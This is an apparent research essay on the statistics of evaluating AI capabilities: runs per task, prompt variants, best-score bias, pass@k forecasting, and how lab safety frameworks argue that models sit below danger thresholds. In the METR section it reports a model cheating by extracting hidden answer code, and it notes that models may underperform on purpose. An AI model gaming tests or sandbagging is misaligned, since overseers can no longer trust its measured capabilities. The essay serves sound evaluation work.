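The right margin depends on what the tester wants to know. If the tester cares only about those 20 tasks, the only remaining uncertainty comes from random variation between runs, and the margin is about 4 points. More runs can shrink that margin as far as the budget allows, but they can't remove the uncertainty about tasks the tester never tried.

Miller gives a formula that separates the two sources of error:

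variance of the average = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

If success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, running every task twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, and running every task four times halves it. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

With 100 runs in this example, trying 100 tasks once each gives a standard error of 5 points, while trying 20 tasks five times each gives 7.6. New tasks are therefore a better use of the runs than repeats if the aim is to estimate an average over a broad field. A tester who wants to know whether a model can solve one particular problem has to repeat that problem.

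Different tasks can also be too similar to count separately. Miller found that the true standard error on a reading test was about three times the simple estimate, because many of its questions were about the same passages.

### How success grows with more runs

Repeated sampling has been known to raise scores since at least 2021, when Chen and colleagues solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised a model's score on a set of software tasks from 15.9% with one sample to 56% with 250. Across several models and sets of tasks, the share of solved problems kept growing as the number of samples increased ten-thousandfold.

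On any single problem, the chance that every run fails shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained that benchmark averages improve much more slowly because a few problems with tiny success rates remain unsolved long after the others. For three tasks with success rates of 50%, 5% and 0.1%, the average chance of at least one success (pass@k) is 18% with one run, 47% with ten, 70% with 100 and 88% with 1,000. After 100 runs, the first two tasks will almost certainly have been solved at least once, so nearly all further improvement comes from the third.

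If testers could predict this growth from a few runs, they would not have to do thousands. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) fit a curve to the distribution of success rates across tasks and calculate pass@k from it. They also give the hardest tasks more of the runs, since those tasks determine pass@k at large k. Their forecasts came closer than those of older methods to results from 10,000 samples per problem.

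A forecast like this depends on the assumed shape of the curve. After 16 failures, a tester can't distinguish a task with a success rate of one in 500 from an impossible one, but 1,000 runs would probably include a success on the first and never on the second. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n runs per task generally don't determine pass@k for any k above n, even with unlimited tasks.

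They then measured the size of the problem using data that Brown and colleagues had released. For four combinations of model and benchmark, they calculated which failure rates after 1,000 runs would be compatible with the results of 16 runs. The highest compatible rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the combination. For one set of school mathematics problems, under one of two ways of treating tasks with no observed success, a forecast of the kind Kazdan and colleagues recommend put the remaining failure rate at least 85 times too low. With 64 runs per task, the range narrowed to about 3% or less in three of the four cases. Forecasts are therefore more trustworthy when they don't reach far beyond the number of runs per task.

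*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies a similar idea to safety. It estimates how likely each test query is to produce a harmful behavior, then extrapolates from the extreme cases to the far larger number of queries a model receives after release. This works only if the test queries resemble those from real users.

### How many runs evaluators use

Run counts vary enormously, mostly with the price of a run. The last column shows the one-sided 95% upper bound on a model's success rate on one task if all its runs fail:

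| Test | Runs per task | Upper bound if all fail |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath Erdős | 1 | 95% |
| Fluri and colleagues, CryptanalysisBench | 2 | 78% |
| *SaaS-Bench* | 3 | 63% |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath: Open Problems | 4 | 53% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 10 | 26% |
| Wharton, politeness test | 100 | 3% |
| Chen and colleagues | 200 | 1.5% |

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), Epoch AI's newer benchmark, gave five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none.

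If a model has no successes and the results are independent, the upper bound on its average success rate across conjectures like these is about 4%. But a single failure on one conjecture is compatible with almost any success rate on that conjecture.

Two successes against none is also weak evidence that Astra is better. If Astra were only as good as GPT-5.6 Sol, two successes between them would both go to Astra about a quarter of the time. But Adamczewski and Bloom made eight further attempts with Astra, and it settled the same two conjectures again in all of them, at a cost of less than $300 each time. Since each of the other models had failed on both conjectures, this is much better evidence of a real difference.

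The extra attempts also uncovered successes that the benchmark score had missed. Astra disproved a third conjecture in two of four attempts, though each success cost more than $300, and proved two others, each in one of three attempts. Another 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures all failed. That is only about three attempts per conjecture, so the model may well be able to resolve some of them.

Finding these rarer successes was expensive. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 for each conjecture settled. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five conjectures settled. Part of that money went on repeating successes, which helps measure reliability but doesn't settle any new conjectures.

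### When runs are not independent

The extra attempts at the Erdős conjectures had different budgets and agent settings, so "one of three" does not estimate a fixed success rate. A model's success rate can also change during a test if the company updates the model or if its servers are overloaded.

Problems that affect many runs at once are more serious. Suppose a faulty tool makes success impossible on half of all days, and the model succeeds in 10% of runs on the other days. The average success rate is 5%, so according to the table above, 59 runs should give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. If the tester does all 59 on one day, the chance is only about 50%, because every run fails on a bad day. Doing each run on a different day would restore the 95%.

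Runs that learn from earlier ones also violate the assumptions. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods in which a model reflects on its failures or uses test results to repair its code. Anthropic's AES sessions passed on notes about failed approaches, so a later session probably had a better chance than the first, and the sessions should not be counted as independent runs. A second run would require restarting the whole project with an empty workspace, so the $100,000 price applies to each run.

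Even perfectly independent runs share one prompt, so none of these intervals includes the variation between wordings.

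## How many prompt variants an estimate needs

Suppose a prompt makes a model decline a task every time. After a hundred failed runs, the tester will conclude that the success rate is below about 3%, which is correct for that prompt. With a different prompt, the model might attempt the task and succeed in 40% of runs. The tester can't discover this by running the original prompt more times, because the model will keep declining, so the tester has to try other wordings of the task, called prompt variants.

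If half of all reasonable wordings had this effect, a tester who picked one at random would miss the capability half the time, no matter how many times they ran it. With five randomly chosen wordings, the chance of missing it with all five would be about 3%.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) gives a real example from tests of AI agents that chose for themselves what to do in simulated public services. In the education setting, 60% of a Qwen model's runs with the original prompt included a statement that it needed an instruction, compared with 0% with one rewording and 100% with another. With ten runs per prompt, the gap between the two rewordings is far too large to be luck. Anyone who had repeated only one of the rewordings would have concluded that the statement always appears, or that it never does.

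### Variation between and within prompts

Within-prompt variance measures how much individual runs differ when the prompt stays the same. Between-prompt variance measures how much the variants' true success rates differ from one another. If a tester runs each of m variants r times, then:

variance of the mean = between-prompt variance ÷ m + within-prompt variance ÷ (m × r)

Extra runs per prompt reduce only the second part, while extra variants reduce both.

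Take a model that succeeds 30% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between the variants' true rates. The between-prompt variance is 0.10², or 0.01. Pass-or-fail results with an average of 30% have a total variance of 0.30 × 0.70, or 0.21, which leaves 0.20 within prompts. A tester with 40 runs could divide them in several ways:

| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error of the mean |
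|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 1 | 0.07 |

With a single prompt, no number of runs can bring the standard error below 0.10. A tester who forgets about wording will calculate a standard error of about 0.07 from the 40 runs of one prompt and report an interval that is much too narrow.

As with tasks, a fixed number of runs gives the smallest error when each run uses a different prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for prompts that are different inputs. In the example above, though, going from 10 prompts to 40 reduces the error only a little. And with one run per prompt on a single task, the tester can't tell whether a failure came from the wording or from chance.

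The formula also explains why repeats soon stop helping. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a study in which going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that, on questions about videos, accuracy was 16.1 percentage points higher with one particular worked example in the prompt than with none. Over five different examples, the average gain was 5.9 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

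Differences between prompts tend to shrink on a benchmark with many tasks. *p1* (2026), a paper on improving prompts automatically, found that instructions that helped with one problem could hurt with another, so the prompts' average scores moved closer together as the number of problems grew. In the Wharton politeness test, gains on some questions also cancelled out losses on others. An estimate of a benchmark average may therefore need only a few prompt variants, even if an estimate for a single open problem needs many.

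All of this assumes that the variants are independent draws from the wordings the tester cares about. Ten light paraphrases of a prompt that calls a problem open will share whatever discouraging effect that remark has. If the variants' effects have a correlation of 0.5, ten of them give only about as much information as 1.8 independent ones. To learn about framing, a tester has to vary the remarks on difficulty, purpose and expected effort, not just the phrasing.

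A test of a feasibility statement also needs several versions of the prompt with the statement and several without. With only one version of each, any difference might come from the wording of those two prompts rather than from the statement. Given the variances above and 40 runs per condition, the standard error of the difference is 17 percentage points with one version of each and 11 points with ten versions of each.

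### Typical, worst and best performance

The mean score over prompt variants estimates typical performance. It is useful for predicting how well a model will do for many users who phrase the same request differently, provided the variants resemble what those users write. The lowest score estimates worst-case performance, which matters to a company whose product has to work however customers word their requests.

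When estimating a capability, the natural target is performance with the best prompt variant, because one good prompt is enough to demonstrate the capability, as long as that prompt is realistic and contains no hints.

Rankings can change greatly depending on whether models are compared by their best score or their average score across prompts. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) compared 16 open models on a task about rhyming words. With their best prompts, Falcon-Instruct-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first with 74%. Averaged over all the paraphrases, they scored 17% and 15%. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend the average for developers presenting a new model, and the best score for someone building one application who can keep the prompt fixed.

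The minimum and maximum also depend on how many variants the tester tries. Another variant can raise the maximum but never lower it, so two maximums are comparable only if they come from equally large and varied sets of prompts. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using percentiles. It treats the 5th percentile of the prompts' scores as the low end for a user unfamiliar with prompting, the median as typical, and the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve.

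Percentiles are more stable, but they can hide a capability that few prompts elicit. If only one wording in 50 gets a model to attempt a problem, the 95th percentile score is zero.

How testers choose variants can also affect the result. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) contains 315 families of prompts, each with an original and four variants that make changes such as renaming entities or reordering clauses. Its creators kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed on it. That is reasonable for a test of what the title calls a "reliability floor", but the average score over such a family would underestimate typical performance.

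### Selection bias in the best score

The best observed score usually overstates the winning prompt's true success rate, because that prompt tends to have benefited from chance as well as from its wording. If 20 prompts each have a true success rate of 30% and each is run ten times, the highest of the 20 observed scores averages about 58% and the lowest about 6%. A tester who reported both would be describing a large effect of wording where none exists. Even with 100 runs of each prompt, the highest score would average about 39%.

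*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average size of this bias when the scores roughly follow a bell curve:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, and h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between the prompts. κ is how far above the mean, in standard deviations, the highest of several draws from a bell curve falls on average. It is about 1.87 for 20 prompts. For the 20 equally good prompts, h² is zero and the formula gives 27 percentage points, close to the exact figure of 28.

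Real differences between the prompts reduce the bias but don't remove it. With the variances from the earlier example and ten runs each, a third of the variance in measured scores comes from real differences between the prompts. The top-scoring prompt will score about 62% on average, but its true rate will average about 41%. The best of the 20 prompts has a true rate of about 49% on average, so the tester has probably also failed to pick the best one.

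New runs of the chosen prompt correct the estimate, because luck in the earlier runs doesn't carry over. In this example they would give about 41%. That is a fair estimate for the chosen prompt, but it may underestimate the model's capability because one of the 19 prompts the tester rejected could be better.

Testing even one new prompt can produce this bias. Suppose the new prompt is truly 5 points worse than the old one, the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points, and the tester keeps the new prompt only if it scores higher. The tester will keep it about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to be 2.6 points better on average.

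Fresh runs are enough if the tester cares about a single task. To claim that a prompt works on other tasks, the tester also needs to try it on tasks that weren't used to choose it, as Mizrahi and colleagues advised in 2024. Cázares lists results from other entrants in the equational-reasoning competition, all with the same model. One prompt scored 99.0% on one set of hard problems and 56.3% on another. A second prompt, which its author had labelled "overfitted" in its name, scored 51.0% and 81.3% on the same two sets. Repeated runs on one set would not have shown how differently each prompt performed on the other.

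Researchers can make the same mistake when they select tasks rather than prompts. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) tested an instruction to develop several approaches and implement the best one. The instruction seemed to raise the success rate by 4.8 percentage points on hard combinations of task and model. When they used one set of runs to identify the hard combinations and another to measure the effect, the gain fell to 0.4 points. Some combinations had probably looked hard only because the model failed by chance with the ordinary prompt.

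*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the winning prompt's score was inflated after automatic prompt searches for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. Depending on the subject and search method, the score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, and 5.2 points too high in the worst group. The paper's method, SIREN, repeatedly splits the questions into two parts, uses one to decide how much weight each shortlisted prompt gets, and scores the prompts on the other.

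These figures probably exaggerate the role of luck, because the reference score uses SIREN's weights. In the main experiments, a prompt that scores 40% gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 30%, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. Part of the gap is therefore the difference between a good prompt and an average one.

### Published methods and their numbers

For their 2024 comparison, Mizrahi and colleagues had a model paraphrase prompts and then checked the results by hand, which left about 240 usable paraphrases per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. They tested each on 100 examples. Roughly one automatic paraphrase in eight was faulty, but including the faulty ones hardly changed the models' rankings. Faulty paraphrases could matter more on a single hard problem, because one that accidentally makes the problem easier may become the best variant.

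For the more expensive OpenAI models, the researchers picked a random paraphrase for each example. One pass samples many wordings and costs the same as an ordinary evaluation, but they repeated the process 20 times to get a stable average.

PromptEval, the method from Maia Polo and colleagues, tests only a small share of the possible pairs of prompt and question. It estimates how effective each prompt is and how difficult each question is, then predicts the missing results. On MMLU, it could estimate the spread of scores over 100 prompts with about as many model responses as two single-prompt evaluations require. It needed few results to estimate the median score but more to estimate the extremes.

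PromptEval's statistical model assumes that a better prompt is better for every question. That may be acceptable for changes in punctuation and layout, but a statement that the problem can be solved could help the AI on solvable problems and mislead it on impossible ones. The method also relies on results from other questions, and there are none when the test is a single open problem.

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, don't recommend a fixed number of variants. Their recipe has four steps:

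1. Choose an acceptable error and a confidence level. They suggest one percentage point and 90%.
2. Define the permitted changes, such as paraphrased instructions or a different order of answer choices.
3. Run a fairly cheap model on a large number of variants (they used 100) and find the smallest sample that reliably reproduces the mean and variance of the full set.
4. Test every model on that many randomly chosen variants and report the spread as well as the average.

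They tried this on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions) and found that the number of variants needed depended on both the model and the benchmark. Across their five main models, the standard deviation between variants ranged from less than 1 percentage point to about 7. By a standard approximation, estimating the mean to within one point with 90% confidence would take one or two variants at the low end and about 140 at the high end.

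The number of prompt variants that a smaller Llama model needed was a safe upper limit for the number a larger one needed, so testers could save money by using the smaller model to set the number. This shortcut could fail badly on hard tasks. If the small model fails with every wording, its results don't vary, and a tester would wrongly conclude that one variant is enough for a larger model that sometimes succeeds.

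Few of these methods have anything to do with long agent tasks. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied sensitivity to phrasing in single-turn tasks, although an agent's early misreading can affect everything it does afterwards. It tests 29 types of paraphrase on agents that work over several turns. Here is how the other work compares:

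| Work | Wordings per task | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mizrahi and colleagues | About 175 to 240 | Short language and reasoning tasks |
| Maia Polo and colleagues | 100 or more | MMLU and short language and reasoning tasks |
| Lior and colleagues | 100 in the reference run | MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA |
| Weinberger and Hozez | 18 | Coding tasks for agents |
| *Read and Ignore* | 4 | Open-ended scenarios for agents |

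The coding tasks were short, typically taking about seven tool calls, and agents solved more than 95% of them with the ordinary prompt, so better wording could hardly help. None of this work resembles an attack on AES or a search for a proof of an open conjecture, and cost is an obvious reason. The reference model in the 2025 recipe cost $420 to run, whereas running the AES project once with each of 100 wordings would cost about $10 million.

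### What a pilot can estimate

Generalizability theory, which education researchers use to plan tests and ratings, offers a way to choose the number of variants. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies it to language models that rate how appropriate language learners' replies are. A pilot study estimates how much variation comes from prompts, models and repeated runs, and a formula then predicts how reliable the average would be with other numbers of each. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) does the same for tasks, prompt variants and repeats. In all 1,000 simulations under its standard assumptions, the predictions identified the most useful change to the design.

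On a single task, a pilot needs at least two runs per prompt to separate the variance between prompts from the variance between runs of the same prompt. Suppose five prompts with ten runs each produce 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 successes. The scores range from 10% to 50% and have a variance of 0.025, but chance variation between runs would by itself produce a variance of about 0.021. That leaves 0.004 for real differences between prompts, a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. The results are also compatible with no difference at all, and five prompts are too few to give more than a rough estimate.

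The table shows how many variants it takes to estimate a mean success rate of 30% with a standard error of 5 percentage points:

| Standard deviation between prompts | Variants needed, unlimited runs of each | Variants needed, 10 runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1 | 9 |
| 10 points | 4 | 12 |
| 20 points | 16 | 23 |
| 30 points | 36 | 41 |

In the bottom row, the model declines the task with half of the wordings and solves it 60% of the time with the rest. In the top row, 90 runs of one prompt would give nearly as good an estimate as ten runs of each of nine variants.

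The number of prompt variants that suits one kind of task may not suit another. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that differences between repeated responses made up 11% to 34% of the total variation on creative tasks, and warns that the share may be different for coding or mathematics. The number also depends on what is being estimated. When two models are compared on the same prompts, a wording that lowers both scores equally doesn't affect the comparison, but it would distort an estimate of either model's typical performance.

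Pilots are least useful for finding a rare wording that works. If 5% of reasonable wordings get a model to attempt a problem, a pilot with ten variants has about a 60% chance of including none of them. Every run will then fail, and the estimated variance between prompts will be zero even though wording matters. As with rare successes, it takes 59 tries to have a 95% chance of including at least one, but here each try is a new variant that needs enough runs for a success to show up.

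## What a failed evaluation shows about a model's limits

One verified success under realistic conditions proves that a model has a capability. Proving that it lacks the capability would mean showing that it fails with every realistic set of instructions, tools and resources, and nobody can try them all. A failed evaluation can therefore be a false negative, as Claude's early replies about AES were.

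How much a failure should change a tester's mind depends on how likely the test was to reveal the capability. Suppose the tester starts out thinking that the model is as likely to have the capability as not, and that a model without it always fails:

| Chance that the test reveals the capability, if the model has it | Chance that the model has it after failing the test |
|---|---|
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
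| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

A tester learns little about a model's limits when the model fails a weak test. An upper bound on the success rate calculated from repeated failures applies only to the tested setup, so the model might do better with a different prompt.

Successes also need checking, because a model may have seen the answer in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of attacks on known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had already seen some of these flaws, so it built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, the model also found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it is unlikely to have memorized.

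### Arguing that a model is below a danger threshold

AI companies set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promise stronger safeguards for models that reach them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that wants to release a model with ordinary safeguards has to argue that it is below the threshold, usually in these steps:

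1. Choose tasks that any model above the threshold should be able to do.
2. Test the model on them with suitable prompts, tools and resources.
3. Observe that it fails.
4. Conclude that the model is below the threshold, and that nobody else will get it to do these tasks before the next assessment.

The last step goes well beyond the evidence in the third step. If the model failed because the prompt led it to give up, the test result is accurate but the conclusion is wrong.

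Decisions about development, release and safeguards can depend on that conclusion. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of its thresholds automatically counts as an acceptable risk for further development and release. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its existing safeguards if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next thresholds.

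OpenAI made an argument of this kind for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can attack many well-protected real systems through previously unknown flaws without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company gave Sol a large computing budget and automatic checks on its progress, then had it attack widely used, well-protected software. Sol produced no working attack of critical severity against any of the software "in standard configurations". OpenAI concluded that Sol was below Critical, as were the smaller models Terra and Luna, which had done worse on related tests.

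OpenAI handled Astra differently a month later. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing any work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. After more tests, some led by experts, it concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold "with the right tools and access". Astra is a stronger model, so this doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong about Sol. But if OpenAI had waited for proof before tightening security, Astra would have spent more than three weeks under weaker controls.

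Treating a model as dangerous when it isn't also causes problems. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6's safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, and it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. These problems are usually easier to reverse than a successful attack, but they are a reason not to assume that every model that fails a test is dangerous.

As models improve, it becomes harder to get convincing evidence that they fall short. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgment than it would like. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as one limitation of this argument that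 these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes. A model might also underperform on purpose, and better prompt wording may not reveal this.

### What frameworks and codes require

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the testing method in the first version of the policy, from 2023, involved spending 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer for further scaling. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced these figures with a general requirement to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to say exactly how large the buffer should be. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and the July 2026 version has no specific rule on elicitation. In it, the company promises to put "significant effort" into investigating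 the case for risk and to share what it finds.

The old numbers had weaknesses. The British AI Security Institute estimates that good elicitation can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, which suggests that better prompts and tools alone could use up most or all of a sixfold buffer. A company could also spend its 1% on thousands of runs with a prompt that makes the model give up. But outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic had spent 1%, whereas they can't easily check "significant effort" unless the company describes what it did.

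Anthropic didn't fully meet even the earlier standard. In a review of the policy's first year, it admitted that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought these evaluations were unlikely to have substantially understated the model's abilities, and it began tracking such gaps.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower-bound, rather than a ceiling" of a model's capability. OpenAI promises appropriate safety margins and says it has treated models as over a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. It also warns that its automated tests are only proxies, so a model that passes one hasn't necessarily reached the threshold.

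OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework also describes one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework gives no details of the capability evaluations. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework.

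Google DeepMind is more specific about resources. It aims to test models with the scaffolding and computing power that people are likely to use in each risk scenario. It also sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach before the real threshold. It may adjust these alert thresholds or test more often if rapid progress makes the safety buffer inadequate.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most detailed of these documents on elicitation. Companies that sign it agree to use state-of-the-art techniques to minimise under-elicitation. Their testing must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could achieve and the tools and scaffolding that the model will probably have in use. Their safety margins must allow for the possibility that the tests under-elicited the model. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a way to show that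 they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Document | Prompts | Fine-tuning | Tools and computing | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No rule | No rule | No rule | No fixed size |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | No rule | No rule | Recognised as a source of uncertainty | "Appropriate" |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | No rule | No explicit rule | Suited to each risk scenario | Alert thresholds and a buffer |
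| EU code of practice | Prompt engineering named as a technique | Named as a technique | At least match attackers and expected use | Must allow for under-elicitation |

None of the four requires a minimum number of runs or prompt variants. A company could try one carefully written prompt a few times and still claim to have followed any of them, though it might struggle to defend such testing as state of the art under the EU code.

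Guidance from outside the companies mostly concerns method. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published guidelines in 2024 that distinguish real failures from spurious ones, meaning those that a fairly small improvement to the setup would fix. A tester following this approach reads the failed runs before counting them against the model, and would probably have noticed Claude's remarks about AES. METR has also written an example framework for developers, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the EU code. The AI Security Institute's protocol lists techniques to try. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has influence through the companies. OpenAI considers its feedback when assessing risks, and Google DeepMind cites its technical reports as part of the discussion behind its framework.

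### What the GPT-5.6 evaluations disclose

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI says it tried various prompts and scaffolds where relevant, but warns that further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more capability than it observed. The warning is well founded, since two memory settings nearly tripled the same model's score on ARC-AGI-3.

The card reports how performance changes with reasoning effort, which is more informative than a single score. If a model's score levels off well before the highest effort, more thinking probably won't help. If the score is still rising at the highest effort, a failure is weaker evidence of a limit. But these results don't show how the model would perform with a different prompt, and OpenAI doesn't publish the prompts for its biological tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the instructions encouraged the models to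 persist or made it easy to give up.

OpenAI does try to correct for refusals. For example, models sometimes decline for safety reasons to answer questions in its 60-question multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, so OpenAI reports both the ordinary score and the score if every refusal or partial answer counted as correct. For the older GPT-5.4 Thinking, the ordinary score was 65%, well below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level, while the adjusted score was 83.8%.

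The same correction can apply to tasks that a model declines because it thinks they are impossible. The observed success rate is then the lowest possible value, and the highest is:

highest possible success rate = observed success rate + (1 − attempt rate)

If a model attempts each task in 95% of runs and succeeds in 40% of its attempts, its success rate with full effort would be between 38% and 43%, assuming it would do no worse in the runs where it already makes an attempt. If it attempts each task in only 10% of runs, the range is 4% to 94%, and the test has hardly measured its ability. These ranges don't account for runs in which the model starts work but stops too early.

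OpenAI gave two outside evaluators, METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, access to a "railfree" version of Sol, which apparently has fewer built-in restrictions. But a model that no longer refuses on safety grounds can still decide that a problem is too hard.

A test of protein design shows how much a score can depend on information in the prompt. The model receives five candidate proteins, exactly one of which binds to the target, but it isn't told how many do. Sol's pass@4 was 7.6%, below the warning level of 30%. A model that knew there was one binder and guessed at random each time would be right at least once in four tries 59% of the time, assuming that naming the binder alone counts as success. The models probably often named several candidates or none. Telling a model that there is one binder could therefore push its score past the warning level even if it knew nothing about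 proteins. OpenAI included only one binder to reflect how rare binders are and to keep simple shortcuts, such as grouping similar candidates, from helping.

METR's evaluation of Sol had the opposite problem, a large number of doubtful successes. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the answer. The estimate depends enormously on how METR counts those runs:

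| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement, and it believes that the harness prompts and exact task wording can affect how often models cheat. Counting cheating as failure may therefore underestimate what the model could do if its instructions led it to work honestly, but treating it as success would credit the model with work it hadn't done.

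Even so, METR concluded that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on Sol's failures in METR's own tests. That is reasonable when those tests are inconclusive, but if OpenAI's scores had come from poor elicitation, METR's conclusion would be partly based on scores that understated Sol's abilities. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR reports that it did not change any conclusions as a result.

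### The strongest elicitation or realistic conditions

The main argument for testers trying as hard as possible to elicit a dangerous capability is that users will do so after release. Suppose that one wording in 1,000 gets a model to do a dangerous task. A tester who tries 100 random wordings will miss it about 90% of the time. If 10,000 users each try a different wording, at least one will almost certainly find it and can share it. Google DeepMind accepts the general point, writing that its evaluations have to be conservative because other actors may put "significantly more effort" into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk.

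Those who favour realistic conditions can reply that most users aren't searching for dangerous capabilities, and that users who do search for them face safeguards and monitoring. Finding the right prompt may also be only a small part of the work. The messages from the AES project are public, but anyone repeating it would still need about $100,000 worth of computing and the skill to check the result.

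That reply is more convincing about money and expertise than about wording. Anyone can copy a good prompt, so testers should assume that even a novice may have one written by an expert. It makes less sense to assume that the novice has an expert's budget. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns help for individuals or groups with basic technical training, while another concerns what a well-resourced team could do, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Tests for these two thresholds need very different resources, but there is little reason to use a weaker prompt in either.

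Testing under realistic conditions can also make comparisons between models fairer. If testers spend a week improving the prompt for one model and a day on another, the difference in scores may reflect that extra work. Maximum effort also has no clear stopping point, because testers could always try one more prompt or spend another million dollars. Extra effort can inflate scores as well. The best of many prompts tends to look better than it is, a prompt can leak part of the answer, and pressure in the prompt to succeed may lead a model to exploit the test.

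Advocates of stronger elicitation can argue that inflated scores come from bad measurement, which testers can guard against by rerunning the best-scoring prompt, removing hints and checking successes for cheating. These checks wouldn't have fixed METR's estimate, though, because excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

A harder objection is that testing has no natural stopping point. The EU code provides one by requiring testers to match the resources of plausible attackers. Testers still have to guess what those attackers can afford, and a budget that only a government could manage today may be ordinary in two years, so they also need a safety margin. Google DeepMind makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone to put significantly more effort into that than it does, so it can also use its own progress in speeding up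 research as evidence. This evidence is convincing only if its staff push the models hard in their daily work and don't simply accept it when a model stops before finishing a task.

Evaluators also have to choose which safeguards to leave in place. OpenAI's published cybersecurity results for Astra come from a special access programme for defenders, because the ordinary version refuses many of the requests. Testing the ordinary version would show more realistically what most customers can do, but it would underestimate the danger if someone got around the safeguards or stole the model. Failure on that test therefore can't establish that the model lacks the capability.

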